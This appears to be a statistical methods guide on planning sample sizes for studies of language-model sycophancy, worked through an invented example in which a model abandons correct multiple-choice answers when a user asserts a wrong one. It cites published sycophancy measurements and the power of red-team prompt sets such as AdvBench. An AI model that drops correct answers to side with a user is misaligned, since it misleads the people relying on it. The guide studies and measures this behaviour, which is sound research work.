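# How to justify the sample size of a language-model behaviour study when questions are grouped by subject and base rates are unknown

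## What the study measures and what a sample size has to achieve

Researchers who study the behaviour of large language models usually give a model a set of questions and count how often some behaviour appears, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects. They then compare the counts between two conditions. A sample-size justification is the part of the study plan that explains why they chose a certain number of questions. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, a review of how researchers defend the size of their studies, noted that authors often just state the number, which makes it difficult for others to judge how informative the study could be.

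### Behavioural rate and base rate

A behavioural rate is the share of questions on which a model shows a defined behaviour under a defined condition. The definition has to specify both the behaviour and which questions count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with the user against the facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options. Their sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user flipped the answer. They gave no rate for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. There, a program first had to construct a sensible wrong answer, so the number of usable questions depended on that program rather than on the model under study.

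A rate measured under pressure also has to be compared with the base rate, which is the rate of the same behaviour in a control condition without pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations to eleven models, once with a line of pushback from the user and once with that line deleted, and took the difference as the effect of the line. In part of the material, one of the models, haiku-4.5, changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any pushback. Anyone who looked only at the rate under pushback would have attributed those changes to the pressure.

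### The running example

The example and figures below are invented to illustrate the terms. A model receives multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, such as law and chemistry, and the researchers keep the questions that it answers correctly. They then continue each conversation twice, once under each of two conditions. In the neutral condition, the user asks the model to state its answer again. In the pressure condition, the user asserts a particular wrong answer without arguing for it. The outcome is 1 if the model abandons its correct answer and 0 if it keeps it. The researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between the rates at which the model abandons correct answers in the two conditions. This difference is the target effect, written δ, and the researchers need to justify its size separately.

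Published studies have used similar set-ups. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the simulated user objects with "I don't think that's correct" and names another answer. The paper uses "regressive sycophancy" for the share of these exchanges that start with a correct answer and end with an incorrect one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls much the same thing "unsupported-yielding" and distinguishes it from the desirable case where a model corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. The example here starts only from correct answers, so every change of answer is for the worse.

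The neutral follow-up has to be bland. *Not One Belief* (2026) distinguishes between a user's stated answer, an empty challenge and a plain repetition of the question, and reports that empty challenges are enough to make models abandon correct answers. "Are you sure?" would therefore be a poor control. The 14 subjects match the categories of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses to check how many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard hold up under a proper test.

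Each question yields two results, one under pressure and one in the neutral condition. The paired difference is the result under pressure minus the neutral result. It equals +1 if the model gives way only under pressure, −1 if it gives way only in the neutral condition, and 0 if it does the same in both. The average paired difference over all questions is the difference between the two behavioural rates.

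### Exploratory and confirmatory work

In a confirmatory study, researchers fix the hypothesis, the test and the sample size before they see the data. In exploratory work, they look through data for patterns that might be worth testing. If they try ten wordings of the wrong assertion and report the one with the largest effect, their work is exploratory, even if they call it confirmatory.

The line between exploratory and confirmatory work blurs easily with language models because another run costs so little. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a search across study settings for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question content and other settings. A researcher could have picked a combination to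 support almost any conclusion. Horton and colleagues had argued that registering a plan in advance brings little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price makes the search tempting and hard to detect afterwards. She accepts exploration as long as authors label it.

A sample-size calculation requires a test that the researchers chose beforehand, because the error rates in the calculation are those of that test. This is true even if exploratory work sometimes provides stronger evidence. Rubin and Donkin hold that particular exploratory tests can be more compelling than particular confirmatory ones in some research situations, and they may well be right.

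### Four terms and one calculation

Suppose the researchers run 400 questions. The model abandons its answer on 40 of them in the neutral condition (10%) and on 60 under pressure (15%), including 10 where it does so in both conditions. The paired difference is therefore +1 on 50 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on 320, and the average is 20/400, or 5 percentage points.

**Standard error.** Another 400 questions of the same sort would give a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how far such averages typically fall from the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool. It calculates the standard error by dividing the variance by the number of questions and taking the square root. Here the variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average difference, or 80/400 − 0.05²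 = 0.1975, so the standard error is √(0.1975/400) = 0.0222, or 2.2 points.

**Confidence interval.** A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.6 to 9.4 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% refers to how often intervals computed this way contain the true effect over many valid applications, not to any single interval.

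The **significance level**, written α, is the false-positive rate that the researchers accept in advance, which is how often the test gives a significant result when there is no true difference. At the usual 5% level, in a two-sided test (one that counts a difference in either direction), an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that threshold is 4.4 points, so the invented result of 5 points is significant.

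**Power.** A test can also miss a difference that exists. Power is the probability of a significant result if the true effect equals the target effect. The probability of a miss, written β, is one minus the power. With a true effect of 5 points and a standard error of 2.2, estimates scatter around 5 and exceed the significance threshold of 4.4 in only about 61% of studies. If the invented researchers repeated their study under these conditions, they would have roughly a four-in-ten chance of finding nothing significant.

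A significant result does not prove that the study was large enough. Kotawala reports a gap of 0.46 points between the models gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 questions. The gap is just significant at the 5% level on one standard test, yet the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Greenland and colleagues also warn against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, since noise can hide even a large effect in a small study. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

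### From error rates to a number of questions

The sample-size formula turns the calculation round: the researchers fix the power and solve for the number of questions, n. Let SE be the standard error and c the smallest estimate that counts as significant. Let z for α be the number of standard errors from zero to c, and z for power the number of standard errors by which the target effect has to exceed c. Then:

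1. c = (z for α) × SE
2. δ − c = (z for power) × SE
3. Adding the two lines gives δ = (z for α + z for power) × SE, and since SE = √(variance/n), n = (z for α + z for power)² × variance / δ²

Miller derives the formula by the same steps. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z for α is 1.96. For 80% power, z is 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The two values sum to 2.80, and the square of the unrounded sum is 7.85.

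With a variance of 0.1975, the running example needs 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.05² = 620.2, so 621 questions rather than 400. Miller's illustration, with a target of 3 points and a variance of 1/9, needs 969. Halving the running example's target effect δ from 5 points to 2.5 would quadruple the factor 1/δ². Raising power from 80% to 90% has a smaller effect, increasing the first factor from 7.85 to 10.51 and the number of questions by about a third. Lakens points out that the customary 80% has no solid justification, and thinks that researchers who weighed the consequences would probably choose 90% or 95% more often.

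In the formula, n is the number of questions. Sampling five answers to one question doesn't increase n, though averaging them can lower the variance. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which can be badly wrong when they come in groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that scores on 100 mathematics problems varied more than three times as widely when the problems came from 10 templates as when they came from 100. The variance of 0.1975 came from invented results. Before a real study, the variance is unknown because it depends on the base rate and on how often the two conditions disagree.

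### Six kinds of justification

Power analysis is one of six approaches that Lakens distinguishes. They support different claims, and a study can combine several of them.

| Justification | What the researchers have to show | What they may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | The population is finite and they measured all or nearly all of it | The rate in that population |
| Resource constraints | Time, money or material set the limit, and the data are still worth having | That this was the affordable size, along with the effects it could and could not detect |
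| Accuracy | The width of interval they need, and an assumed variance | An estimate with roughly the stated margin |
| A-priori power analysis | A target effect with reasons for it, α, power and the planned test | That the study would miss a true effect of at least the target size no more often than stated |
| Heuristics | The rule they followed and the logic behind it | Whatever that logic supports in their own case, often very little |
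| None | Nothing, but they admit it | Only what the estimate and its interval support |

A team that runs every question in a fixed benchmark has measured the whole population, provided it makes claims only about that benchmark. Resource limits apply to every study, so Lakens regards them as at least a secondary justification in every case. They can explain why a team chose its sample size, but they don't show that the sample is large enough.

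Planning for accuracy means choosing a margin of error, and that choice needs a reason. For a margin of 4 percentage points either way, the running example would need 1.96² × 0.1975 / 0.04², or 475 questions. Lakens, following an argument by Morey, observes that people who want a certain margin mostly want it to tell one effect size from another, which means they are planning a test and should calculate power. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) likewise recommends that studies comparing systems calculate in advance the number of cases needed to detect a meaningful or clinically important difference.

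A power analysis supports a conditional claim. If pressure raises the rate by at least 5 points and the assumed variance is correct, a study with 621 independent questions has at most a 20% chance of missing the increase. The researchers cannot claim 80% power for the true effect because they do not know its size.

Heuristics deserve the most suspicion, partly because they look respectable. Lakens recalls that when he began his doctorate in 2005, researchers around him commonly tested 15 participants per condition, and nobody was sure why. He also describes how careless citation turned a recommendation to collect more than 50 observations, unless the effect is large, into an excuse for collecting no more than 50. Miller's remark that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions follows from a target of 3 points and a variance of 1/9, and it could easily become another heuristic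 if people copy the figure without those assumptions.

"We ran 500 questions" is weaker still. If the authors add that their budget ran out, they have a resource justification; if they add that an earlier paper used 500, they have a heuristic. Without either addition, the sentence belongs in the last row of the table, except that it doesn't admit that the sample size is unjustified. It isn't a power analysis, because it gives no target effect or variance. Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest detectable effect, which depends heavily on the variance. With 500 independent questions, 80% power and a variance of 0.10, that effect is 4.0 points, so the sample would be large enough for the running example. With a variance of 0.30 it is 6.9 points, and the sample would be too small to detect the example's target effect.

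*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates statistical power for eight existing sets of test prompts, most of them meant to provoke harmful output. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of them and a newer model halves that rate, a comparison has 22.6% power to detect the improvement. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the power is 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the eight sets are large enough to reach 80% power.

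## Deciding which questions, subjects and models the claim covers

The figure of 621 questions in the running example depends on Miller's assumption that the questions are drawn at random from a larger pool. The researchers have to decide what that pool contains. They need no pool if they only want to describe the questions they ran, but if they want to describe exam questions in general, the pool includes subjects they never tested, such as agriculture or music theory. They have to decide this before they calculate a sample size, because it determines whether they need more answers, more questions or more subjects.

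### Three claims from the same data

Statisticians call a factor fixed when the study already contains every instance that the claim is about. They call it random when the instances in the study stand in for others. Subjects are fixed in the running example if the claim is about the 14 tested subjects, and random if it is about subjects in general. Each paired difference is a sum of four parts:

paired difference = average effect + deviation of the subject + deviation of the question + chance in the sampled answers

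Suppose the researchers claim only that pressure raises the rate on these exact 621 questions. The questions and subjects are then fixed, and the only error comes from random variation in the model's answers. A model that samples its words may keep its answer in one run and drop it in the next. Collecting more answers per question reduces this error. If the researchers use a setting where the model always gives the same answer, the measured difference is exact for those questions. This narrow claim may be enough for a developer who checks each new version of a model against one fixed set of questions.

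A claim about new questions in the same 14 subjects treats the questions as a random sample too, which limits how much extra answers per question can help. In Miller's example of a simple rate, with question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it. The researchers also have to fix each subject's share of the questions, for instance by running equal numbers from each, because otherwise the average effect depends on the mix. Because their pool contains only questions that the model answers correctly, a stronger model would have a different pool, with more hard questions.

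If the claim extends to new subjects, the analysis must treat the subjects as random too. Suppose pressure raises the rate by 9 points in seven of the 14 subjects and by 1 point in the other seven. The average effect is 5 points, and more questions would only make the estimate of that average more precise. Another set of 14 might contain ten of the more susceptible subjects and four of the others, which would give an average of 6.7 points, or the reverse, which would give 3.3. The effect variation τ, the standard deviation of the true effect across subjects, is 4 points in this example. Only more subjects can reduce the error this variation causes, and the section on grouped questions covers what adding them requires.

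Differences in base rate between subjects do not by themselves cause this problem. If the model abandons 5% of its correct answers in chemistry and 20% in law without pressure, taking the paired difference removes that gap.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for model accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The researchers evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge).

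NIST's *New Report* compares confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. These intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, so a team that uses them for a claim only about its own questions understates its precision.

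NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one that asked whether logical arguments were valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task and more between answers to the same question on the argument task, a difference that the average score alone would not have revealed. For a claim about new questions, adding questions would help more on the table task, while collecting repeated answers would help more on the argument task.

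The definition of generalized accuracy leaves open which items count as similar. A new chemistry question is presumably similar to the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, but a geology question may not be. The 22 models scored lower on chemistry than on physics and biology, so adding another science could well change the average. Researchers who use the term have to state whether their pool includes new subjects or only new questions in the same subjects.

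The report's preferred tool is the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that can treat some factors as fixed and others as random. It gave even narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. According to NIST, it requires more assumptions than simple averages, though it offers some ways to check them, and the gain in precision depends on specifying the model well.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) contains a written-out model of this type. The researchers had several language models answer yes/no questions about 200 papers and compared each with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their equation has the form

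log-odds of the response = constant + effect of the language model + effect of the question + effect of the paper

where the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The effects of language models and questions are fixed, while the effects of papers come from a normal distribution around zero. The results can therefore extend to other papers, but only for the same questions.

Such an equation assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, so the same effect can differ in percentage points between subjects. In the running example, a rise from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.59. The same multiplication in a subject with a base rate of 40% gives 51.4%, a rise of 11.4 points. Researchers who plan for a 5-point effect and test with a mixed model need to convert percentage points to log-odds, and the conversion depends on the base rate.

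The equation also gives each language model the same effect for every paper. In the running example, the same structure would let base rates differ between subjects but assume that pressure shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every subject. If pressure shifted the log-odds more in law than in chemistry, this statistical model would understate the uncertainty about new subjects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests random slopes, which let the effect vary, when the condition changes within items or sessions. In the running example the condition changes within every subject, so a claim about new subjects needs a random slope for subjects.

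### The argument for treating test materials as a sample

Psychologists had this dispute long before language models. Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised the statistics of research on language, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment he took from Coleman. One experimenter wants to show that some measurement is higher for nouns than for verbs. She tests participants on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference. A second experimenter uses other words and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both results may be right for the words tested, but both experimenters wanted to make a claim about all nouns and verbs. Testing more participants would only make each experimenter more certain of a result that holds for one list of words.

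The same thing can happen in a language-model study, with repeated answers in place of participants and questions in place of words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ran simulations of tests that allowed for chance variation in only participants or only items. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when the items varied little, so they could more easily miss a real effect. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), proposed mixed models that treat both participants and stimuli as random, and found substantial bias in analyses that ignored either.

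Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects that this literature implicitly treats any set of stimuli as a random sample. He prefers to choose a few stimuli carefully and examine the result for each. One study he reanalysed had 20 pairs of short stories about revealing someone's secret. The average ratings differed clearly, at 2.55 and 3.20, but nearly half of the pairs did not show the effect. He also points out that mixed models assume effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which may not be true of stimuli. In the illustration with effects of 9 and 1 points, no subject has the average effect of 5. A plot of the 14 subject effects would show this without additional data, so it belongs in the report whichever claim the researchers make.

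### The argument from how the data were drawn

Economists face the same problem with workers grouped by state. In the 2022 manuscript of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue that the need to correct the standard error depends on whether researchers sampled whole groups from a larger set of groups and whether they assigned the treatment group by group. If researchers did neither, they should not correct, however much the results within a group resemble each other. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2023) therefore rejects many economists' practice of correcting whenever it makes a difference to the standard error.

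A simulation in the 2017 working paper shows how much the standard error can depend on which groups a claim covers. Abadie and colleagues created 10 million units in 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so the average effect was zero. They then drew a random sample of about 1% of all the units. The ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the group-corrected one was 0.100. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary standard errors gave accurate intervals, and the corrected ones gave intervals that were much too wide. The larger figure would be appropriate if the 100 groups were themselves a random sample from a vast number of such groups, because the standard error would then be about 1/√100, or 0.1.

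The 2022 manuscript's general rule is that sampling by group adds a variance term proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that a group enters the sample. The term also grows with the squared deviations of the group effects from the average effect. It is zero if the sample includes every group (q = 1) or if the effect is the same in every group. The data can show how much the effects vary but contain no information about q, which researchers have to know from how they obtained the data.

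In the running example, every question runs under both conditions, so the researchers do not assign conditions by group. If they instead ran all law questions under pressure and all chemistry questions in the neutral condition, differences between the subjects would mix with the effect of pressure.

Clark's argument and the economists' lead to the same analysis when a claim covers only the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, because the researchers do not generalise beyond those subjects and q is 1. The two also largely agree when a team draws its subjects at random from a long list. They conflict when researchers want to make a claim about subjects in general but use a benchmark whose makers picked the subjects by hand. Clark would treat subjects as random in the analysis because the claim goes beyond the materials. Abadie and colleagues' reasoning implies that this corrects for a random draw that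 never took place, and that nobody can determine q.

For planning, Clark's side has the better case. If the effect varies between subjects, an interval that ignores this variation is too narrow for the wider claim. But the wider interval accounts only for chance differences in which subjects are drawn, not for bias in how they were selected. Every MMLU-Pro subject lends itself to multiple-choice exams, and a model might give way more readily on personal advice or matters of taste. No standard error calculated from the 14 subjects would account for that difference. The researchers would do best to make their confirmatory claim about the named subjects. They can add an interval for new subjects if they state that it assumes the 14 resemble a random draw. If the wider claim is the purpose of the study, they should list the eligible subjects and draw from the list at random.

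The same objection applies to questions, since nobody drew the law questions at random from all possible law questions. Miller himself calls the pool hypothetical. Treating the questions as a random sample is easier to accept within a subject, where another exam writer could produce similar ones.

### Why one model cannot represent the rest

Everything so far concerns a single tested model. Suppose the true effect of pressure differs between models with some standard deviation. In a study of M randomly chosen models, this variation contributes the standard deviation divided by √M to the standard error, regardless of the number of questions. Researchers who test only one model cannot estimate that standard deviation, because doing so takes at least two. If they ran 621,000 questions instead of 621, they would learn more about the effect in that model but still nothing about how far other models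 differ from it.

An effect can differ between models in direction as well as size. *DEPART* (2026) compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. One factor it examines is fertility, the average number of pieces into which a model's tokenizer splits a word. The researchers let the effect of fertility differ by model because tokenizers from different families disadvantage different languages. When they fitted one common effect instead, the opposing effects largely cancelled out. A study of only one of these models could have found a clear effect that had the opposite sign in some of the others. Effects also changed sign in Vaccaro's simulated search.

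Gelman, in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, discusses a cautious default that Yarkoni describes, which is to assume that a relationship holds only in situations very similar to the one where it was observed. Gelman thinks even this can be too generous, since a pattern in a sample may not hold in the population it came from. In the running example, this default limits the claim to one named version of a model, with its system prompt and sampling settings. A team that tests four models can report all four effects and, if all are positive, say so. That is more informative than one result, but four models picked for convenience are not a random sample, especially if two come from the same developer.

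### Matching the test to the claim

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the behaviour appears in exactly one of the two conditions. The invented run of 400 questions had 80 of these, 50 with the behaviour only under pressure and 30 with it only in the neutral condition. If pressure made no difference, the 80 should split about evenly between the conditions. The test statistic is (50 − 30)²/80 = 5.0, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84. The test treats each question as an independent draw, so it no longer fits if several questions share a reading passage, because the passage is then the unit of sampling.

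A t-test on subject means uses the average paired difference within each of the 14 subjects. It requires few assumptions beyond a random draw of subjects and works well when every subject has the same number of questions. A mixed model works better when the numbers are unequal, or when subjects and language models both vary at random, but it requires the assumptions above.

| Claim | Unit of sampling | Suitable test |
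|---|---|---|
| These exact questions | Sampled answer | A comparison based on repeated answers to each question; with one answer per condition, McNemar's test is a cautious substitute |
| New questions in the same subjects | Question | McNemar's test |
| New subjects as well | Subject | A t-test on subject means, or a mixed model in which the effect varies by subject |
| Language models in general | Model | A t-test on model means, or a mixed model in which the effect varies by model; neither is possible with one model |

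## Choosing the smallest effect worth detecting

The running example's 621 questions follow from a target effect of 5 percentage points, but that target has not yet been justified. The sample-size formula cannot justify it, because it only converts a target effect into a number of questions. Researchers have to base the target on what a difference would mean to users or for a theory. The best target is the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change a scientific conclusion or a decision.

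### Why the expected effect is the wrong target

Researchers often plan for the effect they expect instead of the smallest one worth detecting. Suppose earlier papers report that pressure raises the rate by about 12 points. The variance of the paired difference is ψ − δ², where δ is the effect and ψ is the discordant share, meaning the fraction of questions on which the model gives way in exactly one condition (20% in the invented run of 400). For a 12-point effect the variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856, so the study needs 7.85 × 0.1856 / 0.12², or 102 questions. If the true effect is 5 points, 102 questions give only about a 21% chance of detecting it.

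Published effects tend to be too large. Lakens explains in *Sample Size Justification* that significant results are more likely to be published, and that in small studies only large estimates are significant. In one of his examples, researchers would recruit 17 people per condition based on the published effect, but 73 after correcting it for this bias. The effect observed in a small pilot is also a poor target because it is too imprecise.

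An expected effect can also be too small to be worth detecting. Researchers who expected a 1-point increase would need 15,690 questions to find a difference that might not matter to anyone.

When the researchers target the smallest effect of interest, they know their risk of missing anything they care about. With 621 questions, they would also almost certainly detect an effect of 12 points. Lakens accepts the expected effect as a target when researchers only want to know whether that particular effect is present, but they may then learn little about smaller effects that also matter.

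### Consequences and theories

The tutorial *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to set the smallest effect of interest. The most direct is to work out what consequences a difference would have where people use the model. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which covers language models that simulate human responses, bases its threshold on the intended use and sets it in advance, in the units of the outcome.

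Suppose a tutoring service's model abandons correct answers more often when students dispute them. Each abandoned answer costs the service 40 cents in refunds and support. A second check on every disputed answer would cost 2 cents and prevent the whole increase. The check therefore saves money only if the increase exceeds 2/40, or 5 percentage points, and a smaller increase would not change the decision. These figures are invented, but a real team could estimate each one, and readers could dispute each estimate.

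The same calculation gives a very different threshold in other settings. If an abandoned answer about medication cost 40 dollars, the check would be worthwhile for an increase of 0.05 points or more.

A scientific study may not inform any decision, but rival theories can set the threshold if they predict effects of different sizes. In the running example, one theory might be that the model treats the user's assertion as evidence and switches if this makes the user's option more probable than the correct answer. Suppose the theory implies that the assertion multiplies the odds of the user's option against the correct answer by two to three. The researchers check the probabilities the model gives each option before the follow-up. The correct answer is less than twice as probable as the option the user will name on 5% of the questions, and less than three times as probable on 8%. If the model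 would keep its answer to all of these questions in the neutral condition, the theory predicts that switching will increase by 5 to 8 percentage points. A rival theory, that the model reacts only to being asked twice, predicts no difference. A study that can rule out an increase of 5 points can therefore count against the first theory.

Lakens notes that computational models with such specific predictions are rare but provide a strong justification when available. A theory that only predicts "more abandonment under pressure" gives no threshold, since even an increase of 0.01 points would confirm it.

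### Rewording and infrastructure as a yardstick

The pressure and neutral follow-ups in the running example have to use different words. If a change of wording alone can move the rate by 3 points, a 2-point difference between the conditions is weak evidence about pressure. Researchers can therefore compare the smallest effect they want to detect with the shifts caused by changes that should not affect the rate.

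Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, had one language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and a second model remove versions that changed the answer. This left about 20 versions per problem. They then tested eight open-weight models on the original problems and all the versions. They counted a problem as solved either if the model got at least one version right (the lenient rule) or only if it got every version right (the strict rule). Accuracy was on average 74.7 points higher under the lenient rule. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 99.2% under the lenient rule and 38.2% under the strict rule.

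The 74.7-point gap and a 5-point target measure different things, so the gap does not show that the target is too small. The gap compares the best and worst wording of each problem, chosen separately for each one, and it can only grow as researchers add versions. The results for single types of rewording are closer to what a behaviour study needs. Adding whitespace alone made the models miss 11.7% of the problems they had answered correctly, and splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made them miss 48.9%. These figures leave out the wrong answers that the same change corrected. Thakur and colleagues relied on models, not people, to check the versions and the scoring. When they replaced those models, the average share of problems lost to rewording fell by up to 11.9 points.

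When questions are reworded, average rates change much less than individual answers. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models the original and five paraphrases of each question from six benchmarks. On 15–30% of the questions, a model typically gave more than one answer across the six wordings. Yet average accuracy over all models was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. On MMLU, however, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, and Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the original questions in training.

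Hardware can change results too, even if the model always picks its most probable next word. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a processor adds them can alter the sum slightly, which can change which of two nearly equally probable words the model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500 set. With 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit format, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results on different types of processor.

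Agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) add further sources of variation. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited computing resources than with strictly enforced limits. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to calibrate resources for version 4.0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used.

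| What changed | Source | Size of the shift | Comparable with a 5-point difference in rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst wording of each question | Thakur and colleagues | 74.7 points | No, it combines extremes from different wordings |
| Extra whitespace | Thakur and colleagues | 11.7% of correct answers lost | Partly, since it leaves out gains |
| Processors and batch size | Yuan and colleagues | Standard deviation of 9.15 points on 30 problems and 1.04 on MATH500, for one model | Yes, on a test of similar length |
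| Computing resources for agents | Anthropic | 6 points and 1.54 points | Yes, but only for agents |
| Repeated runs of agents | Bjarnason and colleagues | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Yes, but only for agents |

None of these figures transfers directly to the running example, which measures whether a model abandons an answer it has already given. The researchers can measure how much the rate varies with neutral wording by running several neutral follow-ups. If the model abandons 9%, 10% and 12% of its answers after three such follow-ups, the wording accounts for up to 3 points, and a target of 5 points is above that. They need enough questions to be sure that the 3 points are not just sampling error. Infrastructure matters less if they alternate the neutral and pressure conditions on the same system, because a slow drift then affects both rates alike. If they ran each condition on a different system,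 the difference between the systems would become part of the measured effect.

Researchers can use this yardstick to judge which differences they can attribute to pressure, but not which ones matter. In the medication case, an increase of 1 point would be serious even if rewording moved the rate by 3 points. Those researchers should average over many wordings in both conditions rather than raise their target.

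A difference can also exceed the noise between repeated runs and still be unreliable. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a set of experiments with small coding agents, the baseline agent's total scores stayed within 1.17 points of each other across repeated runs. One modified agent gained 4.10 points on new tasks, but the gain did not pass a test across code repositories, and the paper does not call it an improvement.

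### Other models, people and cost

Comparing an effect with a known difference between models can make its size easier to understand. For example, if an older version of the model showed a pressure effect of 11 points and drew complaints, while the current version shows 6 points and draws none, readers can see what a 5-point difference means in practice. The gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard is a less useful comparison because it may be too small to matter.

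Such comparisons require the same questions for both models. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. If a study compared one model's score from before the repairs with another's from after, the gap could be due more to the repairs than to any difference between the models.

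The researchers might also want to compare the model with people, showing that it responds to pressure about as much as students do, with a tolerance of 5 points either way. Suppose students abandon 4 points more of their correct answers under pressure. A model that did not respond to pressure at all would differ from them by only 4 points and count as equivalent. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* points out that whether a model with no response passes depends entirely on the size of the human effect. The tolerance has to be well below 4 points for the comparison to be informative.

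The budget limits what a study can detect, but it should not determine the smallest effect of interest. At ψ = 0.20 and 80% power, detecting an effect of 5 points takes 621 independent questions, 4 points takes 974, 3 takes 1,737 and 2 takes 3,917. The medication threshold of 0.05 points would take more than six million. If the budget covers only 300 questions, the study can detect an effect of 7.1 points with 80% power. If the smallest effect of interest is 5 points, the researchers should say that their study is too small for it, rather than claim that their threshold was always 7.1.

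Cost can also be a reason to stop adding questions. Lakens describes the value of information as a balance between the price of more observations and the chance that they change a conclusion. If the tutoring service would ignore any increase below 5 points, it would gain very little from paying for 3,917 questions to detect a 2-point increase.

### Points, ratios and odds

The threshold also needs a scale, because the same change can look large or negligible depending on whether researchers report the difference between two rates, the ratio of the rates or the odds ratio. The odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a rate p.

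| Neutral rate | Rate under pressure | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 40% | 41% | 1 point | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1.13 | 1.23 |

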